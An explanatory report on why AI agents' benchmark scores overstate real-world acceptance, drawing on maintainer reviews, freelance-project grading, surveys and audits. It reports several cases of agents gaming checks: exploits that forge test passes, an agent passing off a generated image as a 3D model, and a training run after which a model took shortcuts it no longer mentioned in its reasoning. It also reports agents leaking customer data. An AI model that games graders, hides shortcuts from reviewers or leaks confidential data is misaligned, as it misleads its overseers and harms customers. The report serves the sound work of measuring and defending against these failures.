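Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of a benchmark's tasks, expert reviewers would accept its work on 35% of those tasks, and reviewers at a company accept its work on 25% of real tasks. The gap between the benchmark score and the company's acceptance rate is 35 percentage points. The tests' leniency accounts for 25 of them, and the change from benchmark tasks to real ones accounts for the other 10.

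Most of the better studies measure only one part of the gap. Shopify came close to following one agent all the way from its in-house test to a small release, but the definition of success changed along the way. In the release, Shopify counted the workflows that shop owners switched on.

### Fixes that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

METR has twice compared automatic grading of code with human review. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

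METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed all the tests. None was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. In one, the main function was wrong even though the tests had passed.

Fifteen submissions are too few to estimate the size of the gap, and METR's staff were judging other people's projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 fixes by five models. The models were released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The fixes that passed the tests came from 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

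The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each fix. They decided whether to accept it or request changes, as they would in their normal work. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so they sometimes reject work that other maintainers found good enough. METR corrects for this by dividing by the human rate:

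adjusted acceptance = share of all tasks with an accepted fix / 0.68

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and the maintainers accept 24 of its fixes. The difference is 36 points before the correction. The correction divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises it to 35% and reduces the difference to 25 points. The example is invented, but both differences are close to METR's averages of 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it.

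The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be from 55% to 80%, which would put the difference in the example between 16 and 30 points. METR acknowledges that its margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The correction also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject agents' fixes as often as people's.

The difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's figure could reflect either a strict reviewer or strict project standards.

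Many of the rejected fixes solved the problem. METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, it broke something else, or it failed to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it often produced a working fix in poor style where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. A company with looser standards than a large open-source project might accept more of these fixes, and METR makes the same point about the two projects in its earlier trial.

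The 2026 study favored the agents in some ways, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the fixes. But each agent had only one attempt, without the chance human contributors normally get to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes.

The models are also more than a year old. Over the period METR studied, the acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean the gap was growing. This trend is weak evidence, because it mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that were the best available at their release. It doesn't show whether the gap for a late-2026 model is larger or smaller than 24 points.

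The gap looks larger when measured by task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes according to the automatic grader, but the maintainers' verdicts reduce that length to about eight minutes. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths.

### Business requests that emerge over a conversation

In a coding benchmark, the agent gets a written report, but a customer may leave out half of what the agent needs to know. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, and they built two fictional companies inside that software, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers.

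The benchmark has 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation, such as sending a support case to the right team or finding invalid product combinations in a quote. Each kind has 100 requests per company. In the single-turn version, the agent receives the request and works on it alone. In the multi-turn version, a language model plays the user and reveals the relevant details gradually, so the agent has to ask for them.

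| Model | Business sales, single-turn | Business sales, multi-turn | Consumer sales, single-turn | Consumer sales, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 49.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 18.3% |

Huang and colleagues summarize their results as a fall from about 58% to about 35%, but those two numbers come from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19 points at the company serving businesses and 28 points at the company serving consumers, so the summary understates the fall at the company serving consumers.

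The researchers read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations. In nine, the agent hadn't obtained all the information it needed. The simulated user had made a mistake in only one. The better models also tended to ask more questions, which fits the idea that failing to ask caused much of the loss.

Both versions are simulations, so the difference between them isn't a deployment gap. A model generated all the companies' records, and about a third of the experts who examined them didn't rate them as realistic. The comparison is still useful because it changes one condition and keeps the model, the data and the kinds of task the same. It shows how much one common simplification in benchmarks can affect results.

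The agents also gave away confidential information. When a user asked for another customer's details or for internal figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4% of the time in the single-turn tests with business customers. After the researchers added an instruction to decline such requests, it refused 24% of the time. Its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, so a buyer who looked only at task completion would prefer the agent without the instruction.

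All of these models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones seem to be better at such work. Claude Opus 5 averaged about two thirds on Thinkingbox-Bench, whose simulated customers also hold back facts. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra has 65.3. These benchmarks have different tasks from CRMArena-Pro, so they can't show how much its difference of 19 to 28 points has shrunk. But even strong models still fail to ask some of the questions they should.

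### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real work by using 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for paying clients on the freelance website Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

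In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators compare that work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The RLI reports that the evaluators' rate of agreement is 94.4%. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

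| Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The best rate has risen more than eightfold, so the 2.5% figure is out of date. Part of the rise comes from better equipment. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. The center, a nonprofit, developed the index with Scale AI.

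At launch, the evaluators' most common complaint was amateurish quality, which affected 46% of the failed projects. Missing or unfinished parts affected 36%, and some projects had more than one fault. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Projects that took people longer weren't harder for the newer agents, so a company can't assume that an agent will manage the short jobs and fail the long ones.

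The developers of the index also tried to replace the human evaluators, and the attempt gives another measurement of a lenient grader. They built a judging agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. They adjusted it until it agreed with people's overall acceptance rate for four earlier models, which was about 3%. On two newer models, it was far too generous:

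| Model | Human evaluators | Judging agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The judging agent ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so scores from such a judge may help a buyer choose between agents even while greatly overstating what those agents can do.

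A high score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that agents can replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client. But agents do much better on smaller professional tasks. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks such as writing and web research, on which models were already close to human experts in 2025.

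### What surveys of companies measure

Surveys cover real deployments but rarely record how often an agent succeeds. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a survey of 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, reports that 74% of organizations with AI agents in customer communications have had to shut one down or roll it back.

The 74% figure doesn't measure the deployment gap, because a company can withdraw or keep an agent at any level of performance. Suppose a support agent resolves 90% of requests both in testing and with real customers, but the company withdraws it because it once showed a customer somebody else's address. That company counts towards the 74% even though its agent's deployment gap is zero. If another company's agent falls from 90% in testing to 60% in use and nobody notices, the gap is 30 points, but the company doesn't count towards the 74%.

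The most common reason organizations gave for withdrawing an agent was exposure of customer data, at 31%. Invented or damaging answers came next at 22%, and in 16% of cases the company couldn't trace what had gone wrong. Sinch describes all three as governance failures. CRMArena-Pro shows that an agent can complete its tasks and still leak data, so some of the withdrawn agents may have had good success rates.

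Companies that watch their agents more closely also have more reason to withdraw them. Among organizations that called their safeguards fully mature, 81% had withdrawn agents. In *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, attributes this higher rate to better monitoring and "not weaker performance". Technical leaders reported withdrawals more often than business leaders did, at 77% against 69%. The rate was 90% in France and 63% in North America. Companies in both places can buy the same models, so differences in law, caution or reporting probably explain much of the gap.

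Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success with agents better than anything else it measured. This claim is based on a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and people's confidence in their deployments. But Sinch observes in the same article that confidence isn't associated with fewer failures.

In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before release had seen at least one agent or other language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers in the previous 12 months (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The figure was 50% in an earlier round, which Machine Learning Times describes. This is good evidence that passing an internal test doesn't guarantee success. But the survey doesn't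 measure how often releases fail, because an organization with one failure among 200 releases counts the same as one whose every release failed.

In the survey, 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents in August 2026 already allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. In August, 32% already allowed it, but only for low-risk agents or changes.

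One month's drop supports only tentative conclusions. The August round had 140 respondents, and each round surveyed a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August group also included more people with the final say over purchases, but the drop appears among those people too, from 88% to 61%, so the change in mix doesn't account for it. Still, managers can become more cautious because of a news story, a new regulation or a bad week, without any change in how well their agents work. VentureBeat also publishes these surveys as a research product, so it benefits from results that attract attention.

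Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful use. Forrester, which sells research and advice on agent projects, considers the technology ready and blames the gap on uncertain returns, weak governance and confusion over which platform to buy.

A project that a company cancels before release isn't evidence of a deployment gap, because the agent never did any real work. The agent may have performed as well as its benchmark score suggested and still not saved enough money. Counting cancelled projects as failures of the technology also makes agents look worse in companies that run many cheap trials, even though such trials are a sensible way to find out where agents help.

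Surveys can also give the opposite impression. VentureBeat's *What MIT got wrong about AI agents* reports data from G2, a software review site, showing that fewer than 2% of agents fail once deployed. G2 depends on the software market it describes. Its figure counts agents, while Sinch's counts companies that have ever withdrawn one, which explains much of the difference between the figures but not all of it. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of failing, a company would need about 67 agents to have a 74% chance of at least one failure. The definitions of failure in the two surveys must also differ.

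### What an agent and a person achieve together

Benchmarks can also understate the value of agents, because most test an agent working alone. But Pan and colleagues found in their study of deployed agents that people in companies usually check the output.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated Bun, the toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. By comparison, the human-written fixes in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified change about 17 lines on average.

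No SWE-bench Verified score would have led a buyer to expect this. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. A port is a far larger job, but the old program shows what the new one should do, a guide that many large jobs lack. The supervising engineer could also correct the agent along the way.

One success can't show how often such projects work, and people are more likely to write about the ones that do. Anthropic also benefits from the story because it has owned Bun since late 2025. Still, the port shows that agents can do more than the small tasks used in benchmarks.

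Other companies give agents large jobs but limit their authority. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for electricity grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. The bank DBS uses chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

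A benchmark score may understate an agent's usefulness for several reasons. Graders can be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects often check for one specific change and may reject other correct solutions. This seems to be a small problem in SWE-bench Verified, since METR's maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. The scaffold may also be weaker than the one a company would use. And a company can choose which jobs to give the agent, while a benchmark requires it to attempt all of them.

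All-or-nothing grading hides unfinished work that someone could use. In METR's 2025 trial, none of the agent's 15 submissions was acceptable, but METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do a task from the beginning, so the agent might have saved 36 minutes per task.

METR calls these estimates very rough, and its randomized trial from early 2025 gives a good reason not to rely on them. In that trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. The 18 tasks came from projects in the same trial. Time spent instructing the agent, waiting for it and reading its code can cancel out the time it saves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well be gone, but a company has to time its own staff to find out whether a person with an agent does better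 than a person alone.

### How large the gap is for each type of work

In all the comparisons that keep the model and the type of work the same, an agent does worse when people judge its work or when the user doesn't supply everything at the start.

| Type of work | Comparison | Difference | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes to open-source code | Automatic tests against maintainers' verdicts | About 24 points | Mid-2024 to September 2025 |
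| Sales and service requests | Single-turn requests against conversations | 19 to 28 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Early 2025 |
| Freelance projects | Judging agent against human evaluators | 10 to 12 points | 2026 |

The freelance row has the largest relative gap, with the judging agent's figures 2.3 to 2.9 times the human ones. Its absolute gap looks smallest only because the scores are low. For sales and service requests, the higher score was 1.5 to 1.9 times the lower one, and for code it was about 1.7 times. No single percentage describes all three types of work, which is another reason to distrust a universal figure such as 37%.

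For **coding**, the best estimate is that a 2025 agent that scored 60% would have produced acceptable fixes for about 35% of the tasks without help. The rate may be lower still on a company's private code, as the SWE-bench Pro results on startups' code suggest. Adding that drop to METR's 24 points would be misleading, because the two figures come from different tasks and mostly different models. Several 2026 models now pass about 99% of the newer SWE-bench Pro, so its tests no longer distinguish them well, and only a code review could show how much of their code a company would keep.

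For **customer service and sales**, a buyer should expect performance to drop substantially from the benchmark score if the benchmark supplied complete requests and the company's customers don't. The size of the drop for current models is unknown. The expected drop is smaller for a benchmark that already withholds details, such as Thinkingbox-Bench, but its customers are still simulated.

For **design, media and other whole projects**, the human-judged rate of about 21% is already an estimate of how often a client would accept the work, so it does not need another 10 points taken off. The rate applies to projects with a clear brief and no conversation with the client. If a vendor's score for such work comes from a judging model, a buyer could reasonably assume that people would accept less than half as much of the work as the model did.

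When a person closely supervises an agent, the company still pays for that person's time, so the agent is worth having if the person finishes sooner or takes on jobs that were previously too big. None of these differences is the right measure of that. A rejected first draft may be a useful start, as METR's estimates suggest, or it may take longer to repair than to replace.

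## Whether the proposed repairs hold

Buyers could trust benchmark scores more if the proposed repairs worked. These are secure design, patches, replacement benchmarks, closer reading of transcripts, fuller disclosure, and tasks that are private or regularly renewed. The evidence for them is mixed. Patches work on some benchmarks that already keep the agent away from the grader, and fail on most others. OpenAI made the best-known replacement, SWE-bench Verified, and stopped using it after 18 months.

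### A checklist for secure design

The Berkeley group's Agent-Eval Checklist turns its eight classes of flaw into 30 yes-or-no questions for designers. Wang and colleagues group the questions into seven categories:

- Isolation (six items): the grader runs outside the agent's container and examines a copy of the agent's work, which prevents isolation failures. Reference answers stay out of the agent's file system, so they don't ship with the test. Test files are read-only, and the harness checks the grading scripts for changes before running them, so it doesn't trust output that the agent could have altered. If the agent and grader must share an environment, the operating system limits what the agent can read and write.
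- Input handling (four items): the grader never runs the agent's text as code, except in a restricted interpreter, and rejects anything that isn't in the expected format. This closes off remote code execution.
- Judging models (five items): to prevent prompt injection, the harness marks where the agent's answer begins and ends and removes text that looks like instructions. The judge assesses specific claims and replies in a fixed format, and simple rules double-check its verdict where possible.
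- Scoring (five items): short answers must match exactly or almost exactly, and designers try out the grader on wrong answers that resemble right ones. This deals with weak string matching. Crashed runs also stay in the total.
- Evaluation logic (three items): every kind of task goes through the full grading process, the checking functions actually run, and an agent that gives empty replies scores zero. These items close gaps in the grading logic.
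- Permissions (five items): the agent gets only the access that each task needs, without administrator rights or open internet by default. This removes excessive permissions.
- Adversarial testing (two items): someone reads the scoring code and asks what would happen if the agent controlled each input, then attacks the whole benchmark from start to finish. These items can catch any of the eight flaws.

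Some of these checks take little effort. Testing an empty reply would have exposed the flaw in tau-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that does nothing scores 38%. But the checklist treats any task that an empty reply can pass as flawed, and a good customer service test needs some requests that the agent should refuse. For those requests, the grader has to check for a proper refusal as well as an unchanged database.

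The evidence that the checklist works is indirect. In the group's patching experiments, benchmarks that already had strong isolation were much easier to fix. The checklist also covers only the ways an agent could fool the grader. A benchmark could satisfy all 30 items and still have vague instructions, unfair tests, or tasks that models saw in training.

### One round of patches

Wang and colleagues tested whether patches could remove the flaws from benchmarks already in use. They gave BenchJack's exploits and lists of flaws to a second coding agent, the defender, which changed each benchmark's code to block the exploits. They then reran the original exploits and had BenchJack audit the patched benchmarks again.

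The old exploits failed almost everywhere, but BenchJack found new ones for all ten benchmarks. The table shows the hack rates before the patches and after the new audit.

| Benchmark | Before patching | New audit after one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6.4% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 7.9% |
| AgentBench | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23.4% |
| NetArena | 99.4% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80.0% |
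| SkillsBench | About 90% or more | 89.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 94.6% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The hack rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks: WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Rerunning only the old exploits would have made nearly all ten look fixed.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a patch can fail. The defender blocked any submission that added or changed the configuration files the testing program loads automatically. BenchJack's next exploit put its code in an ordinary part of the project, which the tests also load, and passed 400 of the 500 tasks.

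SWE-bench Pro was among the more successful repairs, but BenchJack still passed 171 of its 731 tasks, or 23.4%. All 171 were among the 266 tasks from Python projects, so the hack rate was 64% on Python tasks and zero on the rest. The average therefore understates the risk for a company that writes mainly Python.

On AgentBench, the new exploit passed 135 operating system tasks that the first exploit had not affected. The weakness it used existed before the patch, so the original hack rate could have been at least 48% (435 of 903 tasks) if BenchJack had combined the two attacks.

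### Why patches can't secure a shared environment

On Terminal-Bench, the defender made the harness print a secret random code before and after the test results to stop the agent from forging a report. But the tests still ran in the agent's container, where the agent had administrator rights. The agent could replace the program that runs the tests with one that prints a false pass, and the harness would print the genuine codes around it.

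If the harness adds a program to check the tests, an agent with full control of the environment can change that program, as well as any program added to check it. The harness needs at least one part that the agent can't change, and adding more code inside the agent's environment doesn't provide one.

Wang and colleagues found that patches held best when the grader's information came from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's. For Terminal-Bench, they recommend running the tests in a new container with the agent's work mounted read-only. SWE-bench shows that a new container alone isn't always enough. The agent's code must also be unable to influence the verdict, as in SplitBench.

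### What a hack rate of zero means

Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and patching on the four benchmarks that had improved most in the first round. After three rounds, all four had hack rates below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld were at zero. The paper's abstract describes a drop from "near 100%", although AgentBench started at 33.2%. Because the group chose these four for their early improvement, the results don't show what three rounds would do for Terminal-Bench or FrontierSWE.

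The paper calls WebArena and OSWorld "unhackable", but a rate of zero means only that BenchJack, running on Claude Code, found no exploit in its last audit. A stronger model or an experienced human attacker might find an exploit BenchJack missed, just as the group's second exploit for OSWorld beat its first.

Some patches also reduce cheating by making honest success harder. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on every task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine, so agents can't pass these tasks either honestly or by cheating. On MLE-bench, the defender changed the rule for a gold medal so that an agent must beat the cutoff, not just equal it. In one competition the cutoff is a perfect score, so no agent can win gold.

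A hack rate doesn't measure whether a patched benchmark wrongly fails correct solutions. Designers can check for this by running a correct solution to every task through the patched benchmark. If they publish the result beside the hack rate, buyers can tell a secure benchmark from one that also rejects correct work.

### The history of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark's makers can remove faulty tasks instead of patching the grader. OpenAI did this in August 2024 with SWE-bench Verified. In the original SWE-bench, some tests rejected correct fixes, some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests failed because of how the test environment was set up. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept were supposed to be free of these faults.

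In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

The audit found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 tasks:

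| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. An agent could fix the bug and still fail because it chose a different name.

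The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, an agent that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, but OpenAI mainly found that the tests rejected correct ones. The difference matters to a buyer because rejecting correct solutions lowers an honest agent's score, rather than raising it as accepting wrong ones would.

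OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project involved, had added this setting around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the description and the fix. This shows that all three were trained on some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores.

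OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, so it wasn't a neutral judge, but it published examples that others can check.

The successor soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Coding agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The closer reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they couldn't find faults that the filter had missed.

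The top score of 80.3% was itself a sign of trouble. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passes only the sound ones can score at most 70%, so the top agent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests may have been too weak, or the agent may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer.

The leading models score near 99% on the newer version of SWE-bench Pro, so their scores give buyers little basis for choosing among them, even if every task is sound.

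Replacing faulty tasks therefore helps only for a while. SWE-bench Verified was better than the original and remained useful for some time, but models trained on public code, and many faults came to light only after models had solved most of the easier tasks. Finding these faults took at least 828 individual reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro, which few benchmark makers have the resources to do. OpenAI notes that AI models now make such audits easier, although its human reviewers still judged more tasks to be broken than were flagged in the agent-assisted review.

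### Reading transcripts when the model says less

Reviewers can catch cheating that gets past the grader, and an agent's written reasoning often helps them. Training can make that reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

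A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the change and more than one in three after it. They would also have concluded from the 61% drop that the model had become more honest. Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

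This was one accidental training run at one company, so it can't show how common the problem is. But buyers usually don't know how a developer trained a model, so reasoning that never mentions a shortcut is weak evidence that the agent didn't take one.

Reviewers should give more weight to which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what it submitted. If an agent copies an answer file, the tool calls show it even when the reasoning doesn't. CAISI's review tool already includes tool calls and their results. Evaluators can also test their reviewers by removing the reasoning from transcripts with known cheating and counting how many cases the reviewers still find.

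Tool calls can't show that a model remembered an answer, because it didn't have to look anything up. OpenAI could tell from GPT-5.2's reasoning that it knew about the `edit_only` setting. A model that had learned to leave such remarks out of its reasoning could have submitted the same fix with no sign to reviewers that it remembered the answer.

The choice of transcripts also limits what a review can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 transcripts from five benchmarks of agents that operate websites and desktop programs, all from runs that the graders had failed. The review could therefore find correct work that had been marked as failing, but not cheating or mistakes that had passed. A buyer worried about inflated scores needs someone to read the passing runs, which is why Terminal-Bench's new rules require transcripts for all of them.

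### Disclosing how a score came about

Mahdi Naser Moghadasi found two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi still couldn't tell which to cite, because the reports had used different scaffolds. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) then checked how much information papers give about their evaluations.

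They examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older, static ones, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without working through an environment. They scored how fully each paper disclosed five subjects: the benchmark's exact version, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. Each subject got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and a paper's overall score is the average of its scores on the subjects that apply.

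| Group | Papers | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks | 8 | 0.38 | 0.20 (SWE-bench, GAIA) | 0.70 (AgentBench) |
| Static benchmarks | 4 | 0.66 | 0.50 (MMLU, GSM8K) | 0.88 (MBPP) |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the model or identified the software environment precisely enough for someone else to recreate it. Several named an environment, but its owner can change the contents without changing the name.

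Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers score lower partly because only they are scored on scaffolds and environments, but the study's figures don't support this. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on scaffolds and environments, which is higher than their overall average. Without that score, their overall average would fall to 0.36.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some decisions look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper got 0 for cost although it reports the computing used to train a model, while MBPP got 1 for reporting training costs. If MBPP had also got 0, the static average would be 0.59, still well above the agent average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second scorer might change two or three ratings. If three ratings for agent papers each moved by 0.5 in the same direction, the agent average would change by less than 0.04.

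The small sample is a bigger limitation, because twelve well-known papers can't represent the whole field. The papers that introduce benchmarks also aren't the announcements that most buyers read. Some evaluators disclose more; the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, publishes costs alongside accuracy.

The audit found omissions but no false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend having the harness record these details automatically. They also point out that a paper can disclose everything and still describe a bad test.

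*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each leaderboard would publish information about the quality of its benchmark: audit results, requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could leave out the 82 faulty tasks, so a buyer could see whether the ranking changed.

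An audit trail should also state what nobody has checked. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) marks such items "not probed" instead of counting them as passes. The paper classifies the graders of nine benchmarks and finds only one that judges the form of an answer, or the agent's own report, without checking the values against the truth. This is reassuring about how the graders are designed, but the classification comes only from reading their code. BenchJack has shown that an agent can change what a grader reads and so defeat it even when it compares values correctly.

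### Private and renewed tasks

Models can't memorize tasks they have never seen, so some evaluators keep theirs private. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from private code the company licensed from other businesses. Its tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems, which are closer to many companies' needs than bug fixes in public software. Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold scored highest, at 38.8%.

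The benchmark has only ten tasks. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold and scored 640 runs, an average of eight runs per task for each combination. Repeated runs help measure consistency but provide little information about performance on other tasks. An agent that always solves four of the ten tasks and never solves the other six scores 40%, and the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on similar tasks is 17% to 69%.

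Keeping a benchmark's tasks private also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Researchers could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone could read the tasks and tests. If Real-SWE had the same share of broken tasks as SWE-bench Pro, three of its ten tasks would be faulty, and a buyer would have no way to tell. The secrecy is also incomplete when evaluators run a model on its developer's servers, because the developer then receives the text of the tasks.

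A private test can still be based on public material. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 held-out tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The tasks come from public software projects, so models may have seen some of the original code in training. Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program can't necessarily reconstruct it from memory. That may be true, but we can't tell from the score alone how much the model remembered.

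Regularly replacing the tasks limits the time that models have to learn them. Cognition released version 2.0 of its coding benchmark FrontierCode in October 2026, with larger tasks and stricter grading. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Scores fell for the models it compared:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
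| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by less than five points on the old tasks and by almost 22 on the new ones. The new tasks are harder, so the lower scores aren't evidence that models had memorized the old tasks. Testing for memorization would require new tasks of the same difficulty.

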